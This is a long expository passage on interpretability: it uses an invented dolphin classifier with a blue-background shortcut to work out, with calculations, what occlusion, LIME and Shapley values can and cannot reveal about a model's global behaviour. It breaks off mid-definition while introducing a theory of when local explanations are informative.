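# Can black-box explanation tools reveal how a model behaves everywhere? The case of a dolphin classifier that relies on background colour

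## The dolphin classifier and the question it raises

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a trained machine learning model gives the outputs it does. Many of their tools work without looking inside the model. They change the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. For example, if covering a dog's head with grey pixels makes an image model's score for "dog" drop sharply, the head mattered to that score. This explains the model's output for a single photo, but people who rely on a model usually need to know how it will behave on photos that nobody has tried yet.

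An invented image classifier shows how much those two things can differ. It is meant to tell whether a photo contains a dolphin. When the background is blue, its answer depends only on that colour. On any other background, it depends on the animal's shape. Somebody who explains a few of its answers, one photo at a time, may see only one of these rules and assume it always applies.

### The forum discussion

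The example comes from a comment on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. In November 2022 Jessica Rumbelow, then doing research through the SERI MATS training programme, posted an argument there for "model-agnostic" interpretability, meaning methods that need no access to a model's internals and assume nothing about its design. Such methods could study anything that turns inputs into outputs, including a neural network, some plumbing or a person in a box with a list of instructions.

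Rumbelow was most interested in portability. If dangerous AI arrives on an architecture that nobody uses yet, tools built around today's networks might not work on it. Rumbelow argued that if adapting those tools would take real work, and if a disruptive change of architecture is at least somewhat likely, there is a moderately strong case for spending effort on methods that don't depend on a model's internals.

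Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had made a more everyday version of the argument six years earlier. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* recommended treating models as black-box functions because engineers can then use whichever model works best and keep the same explanation tool when they replace it. A later forum comment, *Why I'm not too worried about architecture-dependent mech interp methods*, considers this portability nice to have but less important for safety. On that view, the main hurdle is understanding any model that produces advanced language, even one at the level of GPT-2 (a language model from 2019), and the second such model should be much easier to understand than the first. This is a forecast, as is the worry that methods tied to one architecture won't carry over to others.

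The dolphin example came from a comment about global phenomena, not portability. The commenter asked how model-agnostic methods could capture such phenomena better than work on circuits, which are sets of connected network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The commenter pointed out that, with the usual tools, the importance of one region of an image depends on the rest of that image. Someone who didn't know that the classifier had another way of working could therefore use these tools and misunderstand the model. A researcher who had found a circuit that becomes active on dolphins in water could do better by using formal verification (mathematical proof about what a program does) to work out which conditions activate it.

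It is unclear from the comment which half of the model's behaviour the investigator misses, and the two possibilities have very different consequences. Suppose the investigator explains only photos taken at sea, and the tool correctly marks the background as what mattered. The investigator would naturally conclude that the model detects blue water and never uses the dolphin's shape. That is wrong, because the model also has a shape rule, but the mistake leads the developer to trust the model too little and retrain one that was somewhat better than it looked.

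Now suppose the investigator works from an archive of stranded animals, all photographed on sand. Every explanation highlights the dolphin's outline, so the investigator concludes that the model is a proper dolphin classifier and approves it. The model then goes into use with its rule about blue backgrounds undetected. Missing the background rule is the more dangerous mistake, because it leaves the investigator confident in a model with a hidden fault. It also fits the comment's wording better, since the commenter's investigator comes to believe that the model is a dolphin classifier.

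### Access and scope

A *black-box tool* uses only a model's inputs and outputs. LIME and Shapley values, two of the best-known explanation methods, can work this way. A *white-box tool* uses the model's weights (the numbers training adjusts), its gradients (how sharply the output responds to small changes) or its internal activations (the values its components produce for a particular input).

A second distinction is between a *local explanation*, which accounts for a model's output on one input, and a *global claim*, which describes the model's behaviour over all inputs or all those in a stated class. "This model never answers 'dolphin' unless a dolphin's shape is in the photo" is a global claim, and one counterexample is enough to disprove it.

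Whether a method is black-box or white-box doesn't determine whether its explanations are local or global, though the dolphin comment more or less pairs black-box with local and white-box with global. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field by Bereska and Gavves (2024), describes a family of methods that use gradients to trace a prediction back to parts of the input. These methods need access to the model's internals, but they still typically explain only one prediction. The review reserves "mechanistic" for work, including work on circuits, that tries to specify a network's whole computation, ideally in something as explicit as pseudocode.

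*Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, divides model-agnostic methods into local ones, which explain individual predictions, and global ones, which concern datasets. Another chapter, *Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, defines the global ones as describing a model's average behaviour, often as an expected value over the data. An average can look excellent even when the model does something absurd on a small class of inputs. Some software computes its global scores by averaging the sizes of the local scores for every training example. In *Summarize with Caution*, Wallach and Wortman Vaughan (2022) call the results "makeshift" and note that the local methods were not designed to give a global view.

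"Black-box" and "model-agnostic" also mean different things, although many writers use them interchangeably (Bereska and Gavves, for example, call black-box analysis model-agnostic). "Black-box" describes what a tool has access to, while "model-agnostic" describes the range of models it works on, so a tool that reads a model's internals can still work on many architectures. A commenter who raised this objection under Rumbelow's post expected alignment research to need that kind of tool. Somebody replied that reading the internals means relying on something specific being there, which makes a tool less general. Both points have some merit, since a method that needs gradients works on practically any neural network but not on systems without gradients. Another response was that maximum generality is easy to achieve and not very useful, because one can describe any deterministic program as a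 Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) and learn almost nothing about it. For the dolphin classifier the question is one of access, so the relevant contrast is between black-box and white-box tools.

The last term, *shortcut*, refers to a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. MIT News describes a model that correctly calls a skin lesion cancerous, but because of an unrelated mark that often appears in photos of cancerous tissue. The model may miss the cancer when the mark is absent. Blue water is a similar shortcut for identifying dolphins. In the commenter's classifier, the shortcut is also *context-dependent*, meaning that it determines the answer on blue backgrounds and has no influence elsewhere.

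### Why accuracy does not expose the shortcut

The comment says what the classifier does when the animal is in water. It doesn't say what happens on a photo of empty blue sea. To calculate anything one has to settle that, and the simplest choice is to let blue decide regardless of what else is in the photo. Write *B* for "the background is blue" and *S* for "a dolphin's shape is present". Three classifiers are then worth comparing:

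- The *shape-only classifier* answers "dolphin" exactly when *S* holds. It does what its makers wanted.
- The *mixed classifier* is the commenter's example. It answers "dolphin" if the background is blue and otherwise goes by shape, which comes to the same thing as "*B* or *S*".
- The *rare-trigger classifier* goes by shape except on one unusual background colour, found in 1 photo in 1,000, where it always answers "dolphin".

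A cruder model that uses only *B* is a useful comparison. Suppose we have 1,000 test photos in which, as in real collections, most dolphins are at sea and most other things are not.

| Photos | Number | Shape-only | Mixed | Blue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, blue background | 480 | right | right | right |
| Dolphin, other background | 20 | right | right | wrong |
| No dolphin, blue background | 10 | right | wrong | wrong |
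| No dolphin, other background | 490 | right | right | right |
| **Accuracy** | **1,000** | **100%** | **99%** | **97%** |

The classifiers have similar accuracy. Even one that ignores the animal gets 97%. The mixed classifier gets 99%, and its ten errors follow a pattern. It misclassifies every blue scene without a dolphin, which is the only row of the table where it can disagree with the shape-only classifier. Because that row is small, a developer who saw the 99% would probably dismiss the errors as noise. The rare-trigger classifier is even harder to catch from its accuracy. If one of the thousand photos contains the trigger, the classifier scores 99.9% when that photo has no dolphin and 100% when it does.

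The shortcut's effect on accuracy depends on where the model is used next. Suppose a survey plane takes 1,000 photos of open blue sea, 50 of them with a dolphin. The mixed classifier labels all 1,000 "dolphin" and is right on 50, an accuracy of 5%. The shape-only classifier still labels every photo correctly. An investigator would therefore want a global claim about the model, not just a good test score.

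### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the dolphin comment runs roughly as follows.

1. A local explanation is conditional on its input: it accounts for the output on that input and may not hold for others.
2. A model can follow different rules in different contexts.
3. The inputs that somebody chooses to explain may leave out one of those contexts.
4. Analysis of a model's internals does not depend on which inputs somebody sampled.
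5. So global claims about a model need white-box tools.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, though it assumes that the tool explains the single photo correctly. Premise 2 is hard to deny as a possibility, since a network could learn the rule "*B* or *S*". Rumbelow has since suggested that a language model might similarly have two separate representations of happiness where a human expects one. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained models split a concept like this.

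Premise 3 depends heavily on how the investigator picks the photos. If the investigator draws ten at random from the 500 that contain a dolphin, the chance that all ten have a blue background is about two in three (0.96^10), so the shape rule is easy to miss. With the mixed classifier, the blue rule is almost impossible to miss by chance, because 96% of the dolphin photos have blue backgrounds. The investigator would miss it only by using a skewed source, such as the archive of strandings.

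The rare-trigger classifier reverses this. An investigator who explains its decisions on 100 photos chosen at random from a large collection has about a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger colour. If the colour never appears, every explanation will show only shape, so honest random sampling usually leads to the dangerous mistake. The rare-trigger classifier is therefore a much better example for the commenter's purpose than the dolphin classifier.

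Premise 4 has some serious support. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, calls estimates "mechanistic" if they are deduced from a model's structure. The Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks that nobody has yet fully explained, contrasts these with estimates from sampling, which generalise from individual examples. A toy case in *Competing with sampling*, also from the Center, shows most clearly how much knowing the structure can help. A model's output depends on three independent conditions all holding at once. Estimating how often that happens by running the model and counting would take roughly 10^18 samples. Somebody who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 × 10^6 samples. (The numbers fit conditions that each hold about one time in a million.)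 As the Center itself says, the example is simplistic, and real networks will need far more sophisticated structural knowledge.

That only partly supports the premise, though. Even in the toy case the investigator still samples, only much less. And an estimate that doesn't depend on samples can still be poor. *AlgZoo* gives the example of a model that has to choose between ten numbers. Before any analysis, one can "deduce" an accuracy of 10%, and this counts as a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one.

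A more awkward problem is that a lot of white-box work starts from a dataset. Rumbelow, who also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, gives a made-up example. A researcher who wants to find where a model represents harmfulness collects examples of harmful text and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The examples leave out some kinds of harm, because nobody can think of them all in advance. The probe then does well on every kind the researcher included but misses the others, and gives no sign that anything is missing.

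The commenter's method has the same weakness. It starts with a circuit that activates on pictures of dolphins in water, so someone must first think to collect those pictures. A researcher with only the stranding archive would have no more reason to look for a blue-water circuit than to run a black-box tool on a sea photo. Only the later step, in which formal verification works out what activates the circuit, could avoid depending on the choice of samples. Premise 4 therefore looks much stronger for checking a circuit that a researcher already has than for finding it.

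Finally, the conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true. They show that a badly chosen set of local explanations can mislead. The conclusion that "global claims need white-box tools" also requires that no black-box method can do better, and for the mixed classifier one easily can. Molnar's chapter on global methods describes the partial dependence plot, which gives a model's expected prediction at each value of one feature, averaged over everything else. We can apply the same idea to background colour. If we change the background of all 1,000 photos to blue, the mixed classifier labels all of them "dolphin", but if we change it to sand, it labels only 500 that way. The shape-only classifier labels 500 photos "dolphin" in both cases. This test distinguishes the two models without looking inside either, provided that somebody thinks to try blue. With the rare-trigger classifier,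 the investigator would have to think of one unusual colour among all the possible ones.

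## What occlusion, LIME and Shapley values say about the dolphin classifier

Premise 1 of the dolphin argument is that a local explanation accounts for a model's output on one photo and may not hold for others. The classifiers are simple enough to check this by hand if every photo is treated as two segments, a background and an animal. The variable *b* is 1 if the background is blue, and *s* is 1 if the animal segment shows a dolphin's shape. Each is 0 otherwise. In a photo of empty sea, the animal segment is empty, so *s* = 0. The mixed classifier outputs 1, meaning "dolphin", if *b* or *s* is 1. The shape-only classifier outputs *s*.

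Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all work by removing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. A photo can't have a hole in it, so the tool has to fill the gap with something, called the *replacement value*. Flat grey is a common choice. Assume for now that a grey patch is neither blue nor dolphin-shaped, so that removing a segment sets its letter to 0.

### A dolphin at sea

*Occlusion* covers one part of the photo at a time, runs the model again and scores that part by how far the output falls. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) describes an early version in which a patch of fixed size moves across the image and the fall at each position is plotted on a heat map, or *saliency map*. (Rumbelow published this paper under the name Cooper.) A commenter on Rumbelow's forum post, *a case for model agnostic interpretability*, had reviewed the more mathematical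 alternatives and seen no good argument that they were better.

For a dolphin at sea, *b* and *s* are both 1. If we cover the animal, the water is still blue and the mixed classifier still outputs "dolphin". If we cover the water instead, the dolphin's shape is still there and the output is again "dolphin". Because either feature is enough by itself, occlusion scores both segments 0. The output would change if we covered both at once, but occlusion never does that.

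Cooper and colleagues' method covers large regions of an image first, then smaller ones inside the regions that mattered. They concede that because it covers only one place at a time, it misses cases where two objects, such as a microwave and an oven in a kitchen photo, matter more together than the sum of their separate effects.

The mixed classifier's two zeros, one for the animal and one for the background, are informative to a careful reader, even though they look like a failed explanation. With the shape-only classifier, covering the dolphin takes the output from 1 to 0, so the animal scores 1 and the background 0. With the mixed classifier, covering the dolphin leaves a grey patch on blue water that the model still calls a dolphin, which no proper dolphin detector would do. This is the usual case, since 480 of the 500 dolphin photos have blue backgrounds.

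LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes several parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it, and Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out exactly what it does with photos:

1. It cuts the photo into *superpixels*, patches of similar colour.
2. It makes new versions of the photo, 1,000 by default. For each version it tosses a fair coin for every patch to decide whether to keep or replace it.
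3. It runs the model on every version.
4. It gives each version a weight, which is larger the more of the original photo is left.
5. It fits a linear formula to the results, with one coefficient per patch, so that adding up the coefficients of the patches present comes as close as possible to the model's output.

The coefficients are the attributions. LIME then highlights the patches with the largest positive ones, usually the top five.

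With two segments, the photo has only four possible versions. For the dolphin at sea, the mixed classifier outputs 1 on the intact photo, 1 with only the background, 1 with only the animal and 0 on plain grey. Suppose first that all four versions count equally in the fit. The coefficient for the background is then the average output with the background present minus the average output without it, which is (1 + 1)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The animal also gets 0.5, and the constant term is 0.25. Because the fitted formula adds a fixed amount for each segment, it can't match a classifier that outputs 1 with either segment or both and 0 with neither. It gives 1.25 for the intact photo, 0.75 for each version with one segment and 0.25 for plain grey, so it is wrong by 0.25 every time.

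LIME's default weights are far from equal. If *r* is the share of segments that a version has lost, its weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-r})^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25.$$

The weight is 1 for the intact photo, about 0.50 for a version missing one segment and about 0.0003 for plain grey. Only the plain grey version changes the classifier's answer, and at that weight it has almost no effect on the fit. Both coefficients drop to about 0.001 (leaving out a small penalty in the software that also pulls them towards zero), so default LIME practically agrees with occlusion on this photo.

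Real photos have something like a hundred patches, which changes the numbers again. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that fires only if every pixel of a fixed shape is lit. When the shape was spread over *p* patches, each patch got a coefficient of roughly 1/2^(*p*−1), because a patch makes a difference only in versions that keep all the shape's other patches. A dolphin spread over five patches would get about 0.06 on each, even from a model that uses nothing else. Ribeiro and colleagues had noticed a related limit. If a model calls sepia-toned photos "retro", the presence or absence of patches can't explain why. The dolphin classifier's reliance on blue water is a similar but less extreme case, since the water is in a particular part of the photo.

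Removing several things at once does help with masking in trained models. Ribeiro and colleagues built classifiers for book and DVD reviews that used at most ten features for any review, so they knew what a good explanation ought to find. A greedy procedure that took features out one by one fell well behind on decision trees, where losing a single feature often had no effect on the prediction. LIME found more than 90% of the right features. (In their better-known demonstration, a model that tells wolves from huskies by the snow, the shortcut has no second rule to mask it.)

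*Shapley values* come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payment among players who earned it jointly. The idea is to add the features one at a time, note how much the output rises as each one joins, and average over every order in which they could have joined. In the form that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought to machine learning under the name SHAP, the score of feature *i* is

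$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here *F* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the tool keeps only the features in *S* and replaces the rest. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula for the background shrinks to

$$\phi_b = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(b) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(b,s) - v(s)\bigr].$$

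For the dolphin at sea with grey replacement, this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5. The segment added first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average.

Shapley scores always add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output with everything removed. Occlusion scores don't here, since both are 0 and the difference is 1. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy this condition and two others. The first is that a feature already missing from the input gets a score of 0. The second is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The proof assumes a definition of "removed" but doesn't show how to choose one.

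The scores were also checked against human intuition. Participants heard about three men who were paid according to the best score any of them achieved in a quiz. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5 between them, and participants had to divide it. "*b* or *s*" is the same kind of problem, because it equals the larger of two numbers that are each 0 or 1. People's answers matched Shapley values (which give $3, $2 and nothing) much better than they matched LIME. This is decent evidence that Shapley values share out credit as people would, but an investigator who has to approve a model needs to know what it will do when one of the features is missing, which this evidence doesn't show.

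The difference appears when the comparison includes other models. The table gives scores for the same dolphin at sea, using grey as the replacement colour. Each pair of scores is written as background / animal.

| Model | Occlusion | LIME, default weights | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (*b* or *s*) | 0 / 0 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Shape-only | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Blue alone | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
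| Needs both (*b* and *s*) | 1 / 1 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Always "dolphin" | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Shapley values can't distinguish the mixed classifier from one that needs both blue water and a dolphin, although the two have opposite faults: the mixed one reports dolphins in empty sea, and the other misses every dolphin on a beach. Occlusion separates these two but can't distinguish the mixed classifier from a model that always answers "dolphin". Someone can tell all five models apart by running both tools, or by looking at the four outputs before any formula turns them into scores. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) criticises methods of this kind more generally because they usually collapse what they measured into a single score per region.

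### A dolphin on sand

For a stranded dolphin, *b* = 0 and *s* = 1. Covering the animal with grey lowers the mixed classifier's output from 1 to 0, as does covering both the animal and the sand. Covering only the sand leaves the output at 1, because the dolphin is still visible. The output equals *s* in every case, so occlusion, LIME under either weighting and Shapley values all assign 1 to the animal and 0 to the background.

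The shape-only classifier gets exactly the same scores. The explanation is correct, since the model did use shape on this photo, but the tool never made the background blue. The dolphin comment depends on this case, and an investigator with only the archive of strandings would see it repeatedly.

Suppose the tool fills gaps with blue instead of grey. Occlusion still misses the shortcut. Turning the sand blue changes nothing as long as the dolphin is in the picture, and covering the dolphin leaves sand behind it. To see the rule from this photo, a tool has to take the animal out and put blue in at the same time. Shapley values do include that combination. The four outputs are now *v*(*b*, *s*) = 1 for the intact photo, *v*(*s*) = 1 for the dolphin on blue, *v*(*b*) = 0 for the sand without the dolphin and *v*(∅) = 1 for nothing but blue. The background's score is therefore

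½(0 − 1) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.5,

and the animal's is +0.5. A negative score means that the sand made "dolphin" less likely than blue would have, which gives the shortcut away. The shape-only classifier would still get 0 and 1. An equally weighted LIME fit gives the same −0.5 and 0.5, but with its default weights LIME gives about −0.001 and 0.999, so it misses the rule even when it has the right colour.

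### Replacements taken from other photos

Few people would think of using blue unless they already suspected that the classifier relied on it. A less arbitrary option is to fill the gap with the matching segment from other photos in the collection and average the results. The value *v*(*S*) is then the model's average output when the segments in *S* come from the photo being explained and the rest come from a photo chosen at random.

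The earlier collection of 1,000 photos supplies what we need. It has 500 photos with a dolphin and 490 with a blue background. The mixed classifier answers "dolphin" on 510, so its average output with nothing fixed is *v*(∅) = 0.51. For the stranded dolphin:

- Keep the sand and draw the animal at random. The output is 1 whenever the drawn photo has a dolphin, so *v*(*b*) = 0.5.
- Keep the dolphin and draw the background at random. The output is always 1, so *v*(*s*) = 1.
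- Keep both, and *v*(*b*, *s*) = 1.

The background's Shapley value is ½(0.5 − 0.51) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.005, and the animal's is ½(1 − 0.51) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.495. For the shape-only classifier, *v*(∅) is 0.5, so the background scores 0 and the animal scores 0.5.

This time the shortcut slightly affects the result for the sand photo. The effect comes entirely from the ten photos of blue sea without a dolphin. If a tool saved time by drawing only 100 of the 1,000 photos as replacements, it would have about a one in three chance of drawing none of those ten, and would then return exactly 0.

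For the dolphin at sea, keeping either segment guarantees an output of 1, so the background and the animal each score ½(1 − 0.51) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.245. For blue sea with no dolphin, *v*(*b*) is 1, while keeping the empty animal segment and drawing the background gives *v*(*s*) = 0.49. The background scores ½(1 − 0.51) + ½(1 − 0.49) = 0.5 and the animal segment scores ½(0.49 − 0.51) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.01.

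The remaining photos, such as one of a cat on a beach, contain neither blue nor a dolphin. They make up nearly half the collection but are easy to overlook because the model correctly answers "no". Here *v*(*b*) = 0.5, *v*(*s*) = 0.49 and the intact photo gives 0. The background scores ½(0.5 − 0.51) + ½(0 − 0.49) = −0.25 and the animal segment ½(0.49 − 0.51) + ½(0 − 0.5) = −0.26.

| Photo | Number | Mixed: background / animal | Shape-only: background / animal |
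|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, blue background | 480 | 0.245 / 0.245 | 0 / 0.5 |
| Dolphin, other background | 20 | −0.005 / 0.495 | 0 / 0.5 |
| No dolphin, blue background | 10 | 0.5 / −0.01 | 0 / −0.5 |
| No dolphin, other background | 490 | −0.25 / −0.26 | 0 / −0.5 |

The background score is clearly nonzero on 980 of the 1,000 photos. An investigator who used an explanation tool on a single photo of a cat on a beach would learn that the beach had counted against "dolphin", and could then ask which background would have counted for it. The investigator with the stranding archive misses this partly because every photo there has a dolphin in it.

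The scores depend on how the tool draws replacements from the data. When the calculation above removed both segments, it replaced them with the two segments of a single random photo. Backgrounds and animals therefore stayed in their usual pairings, and blue without a dolphin hardly ever came up. Suppose instead that the tool shuffles the two separately, taking a background from one photo and an animal from another. The output with nothing fixed becomes 1 − 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745, and the sand's score becomes ½(0.5 − 0.745) = −0.12. The shortcut is now easy to see from the sand photo itself. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) recommends this sort of shuffling for a related purpose, averaging scores over many inputs to decide which features a model ignores.

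A third option keeps every combination realistic by filling in the animal segment of a sand photo only from photos whose background isn't blue. Lundberg and Lee define their values this way, with a conditional average, and then assume that features are independent to make the calculation practical. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two versions agree only if the features are independent, and dolphins and blue water are not. Only 20 of the 510 photos without a blue background contain a dolphin, so *v*(*b*) drops to 0.039 and the sand's score is ½(0.039 − 0.51) = −0.235.

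The same calculation gives the sand a score of ½(0.039 − 0.5) = −0.230 for the shape-only classifier, which ignores the background completely, so such a score is not clear evidence that a model relies on the background. The background gets a score because sand is evidence that no dolphin is around, and a conditional average includes that evidence whether or not the model uses it. At sea, the shape-only classifier gets 0.240 for the background and 0.260 for the animal, while the mixed classifier gets 0.245 for each. The scores for the good model and the faulty one are almost indistinguishable on all 500 dolphin photos.

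Here are the Shapley scores of the same patch of sand, behind the same dolphin:

| Replacement | Mixed classifier | Shape-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both segments from one random photo | −0.005 | 0 |
| Segments shuffled separately | −0.12 | 0 |
| Only realistic combinations | −0.235 | −0.230 |

An explanation therefore depends on the replacement value as well as on the photo. Premise 1 still holds, but in a weaker form than the dolphin comment suggests, because a local explanation also reflects how the model behaves on the altered photos. A tool that takes its replacements from a large collection can detect a rule that the original photo never triggered.

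### What real tools put in the gap

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists the replacements that existing methods use, including fixed default values such as grey pixels, blurring and random draws from a distribution. Descriptions of the replacement differ even for LIME alone. Ribeiro and colleagues describe patches as greyed out, Lundberg and Lee say LIME uses an average of neighbouring pixels, and Garreau and Mardaoui say the default is the patch's own average colour.

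That default fails on the dolphin example because the average colour of a patch of blue water is blue. "Removing" the sea leaves it blue, so the mixed classifier outputs "dolphin" on all four versions of the photo and every score is 0. The background would score 0 even for the model that uses only blue. Garreau and Mardaoui note that, under their formula, a patch that is important to the prediction can score near zero if its replacement looks much like it. Rumbelow's own method has the same problem, since it also fills a region with its average colour. Cooper and colleagues preferred that to blurring or to the average colour of the whole dataset because it did about 1% better on a benchmark, but they describe the best choice of replacement as an open question.

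*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) shows that the problem is hard to fix on real photos. It tests eight simple rules for colouring the hidden patches on a photo of a sticking plaster where default LIME fails to pick out the plaster. The rules include black, the average of the whole image and the average of the neighbouring patches. None of the eight ranked the plaster first. The paper attributes this to similar colours and to patches whose outline gives away what was there. The second explanation would also undermine the assumption about grey made above, because superpixels tend to follow an object's edges, and a grey patch in the outline of a dolphin still has a dolphin's shape.

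Their remedy is to fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model, an idea they take from LIME-G, the variant of LIME in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). With a newer generator, the altered photos look far more natural. They score 6.7 on a standard measure of distance from real photos, where lower is better, against 30.5 for photos filled with LIME's average colours. The plaster also ranks first. However, the generator can restore the object that was masked. When Lindl and colleagues masked some rose hips, it reconstructed them from a few leftover pixels at the edges, and they had to widen the mask by eight pixels to remove them.

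This approach would probably do badly on the dolphin classifier. Given a dolphin with its surroundings missing, a generator will most likely fill in blue water. This is the realistic-combinations problem again, because the more a generator has learned about where dolphins live, the less often it will produce the unusual pictures that distinguish the mixed classifier from the shape-only one.

Sarpong and Commey conclude from a survey of 105 works that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they want anyone who publishes attributions to state which replacement they used and what other choices they made. For the dolphin classifier, readers could then see that a tool that used only grey had never tried a blue background.

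### The rare trigger

Choosing a different replacement does not help as easily with the rare-trigger classifier, which classifies by shape except when the background is one unusual colour. Suppose one of the 1,000 photos has that background colour and contains no dolphin. With grey replacement, the other 999 photos get exactly the scores they would get from the shape-only classifier.

Drawing replacements from the collection barely changes this. The average output with nothing fixed is 0.501, so the background behind an ordinary dolphin scores ½(0.5 − 0.501) = −0.0005. It scores −0.001 on the cat photo, which was revealing before. A tool that draws 100 photos as replacements misses the trigger nine times in ten and then reports exactly 0. Shuffling the segments separately doesn't help either, because the colour itself is rare, not just its combination with a missing dolphin.

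The fault is obvious in the Shapley values for the trigger photo, where the background scores ½(1 − 0.501) + ½(1 − 0.001) = 0.749 and the empty animal segment scores −0.25. The tool works well on that photo, but the investigator has to find it first. With the mixed classifier, 980 photos in 1,000 would have revealed the fault, which is another reason to prefer the rare trigger as the example.

### Whether saliency maps respond to the model at all

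All these calculations assume that the tool measures the model. A commenter on Rumbelow's post had heard from a machine learning researcher that saliency maps had proved unreliable in a variety of experiments. Rumbelow replied that the worry probably came from one paper, which showed that some saliency maps explained no more than an edge detector does. Rumbelow said this was true only of some gradient-based methods, which need access to the model's internals, and that methods that alter the input don't have the same kind of problem. If that is right, the best-known failure of saliency maps counts against white-box tools.

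In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses what it has learned. In one test, they replaced the weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

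Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with GradCAM. Its map of a bird stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. Such a map looks convincing because it traces the outlines in the photo, but an edge detector does that without any model.

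Rumbelow describes the evidence accurately. The methods that failed all use gradients, and Adebayo and colleagues did not test occlusion or LIME. There is also good reason to expect black-box tools to do better, because they compute their scores only from the model's outputs. If scrambling the weights makes the output the same for every photo, every occlusion score is 0. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also credits black-box methods with easing the doubts about gradient-based ones.

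Plain gradients passed, though, so the use of gradients alone can't explain the failures. LIME's pictures could also still mislead viewers in much the same way as an edge detector's, because its superpixels follow the colours in the photo whatever the model is. The superpixels would get different scores with a random network, but the highlighted ones would still have the tidy outlines of real objects. Cooper and colleagues checked that their maps of handwritten digits differed sensibly from one candidate digit to another, which is a useful test but doesn't involve scrambling anything.

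*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the original verdict, arguing that the results depend on the task. It replaces the ordinary photos with images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. One model learns to name the shape in the image and another learns to name the digit, so a good method should highlight different objects for the two models. Guided backpropagation did this and passed the modified checks, as did plain gradients.

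That design is closer to what the dolphin investigator needs. Comparing a trained model with a scrambled one shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. Grey occlusion would pass that test on the stranded dolphin but still give the mixed and shape-only classifiers identical scores. Comparing two trained models that use different features is a harder test, but even this works only on images that can reveal the difference between them.

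## What one explanation rules out about the rest of the model

With grey replacement, the mixed and shape-only classifiers give identical scores on a stranded dolphin. We can see how much that matters by counting the other classifiers that would have produced the same scores.

Suppose a classifier can respond only to *b* (is the background blue?) and *s* (is there a dolphin's shape?). There are four kinds of photo and two possible answers to each, so sixteen classifiers are possible. The answer "dolphin" on the stranded animal eliminates eight of them. The Shapley scores, 1 for the animal and 0 for the background, eliminate four more, because they show that the classifier would have answered "no" without the dolphin. The remaining four agree on every photo without blue in it. On blue backgrounds, one answers "dolphin" only when the shape is present, one always does (the mixed classifier),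 one never does, and one does only when the shape is absent. So the explanation has given the investigator no information about how the classifier treats blue backgrounds, as premise 1 of the dolphin argument would lead us to expect.

By contrast, if the scores for a dolphin at sea are 1 for the animal and 0 for the background, only one of the sixteen classifiers fits, the one that uses shape alone, so one local explanation is enough to settle a global claim. This works because the tool's four versions of the photo happen to cover all four kinds, and because we assumed that the classifier can't respond to anything else.

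The proof fails without that last assumption. If the classifier can also recognise one unusual background colour, there are two more kinds of photo on which the explanation places no limits, so four classifiers fit the explanation, including the rare-trigger classifier. Each further colour multiplies that number by four, so with ten unusual colours about a million classifiers fit.

### A definition of "informative"

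Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, developed this way of counting into a general theory. ("Post-hoc" means that the explanation comes after training, for a model that nobody designed to be easy to read.) They start from a class $\mathcal F$ containing every model that the investigator considers possible. If *f* is the real model, $x_0$ the input and $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$ the explanation, two smaller classes follow:

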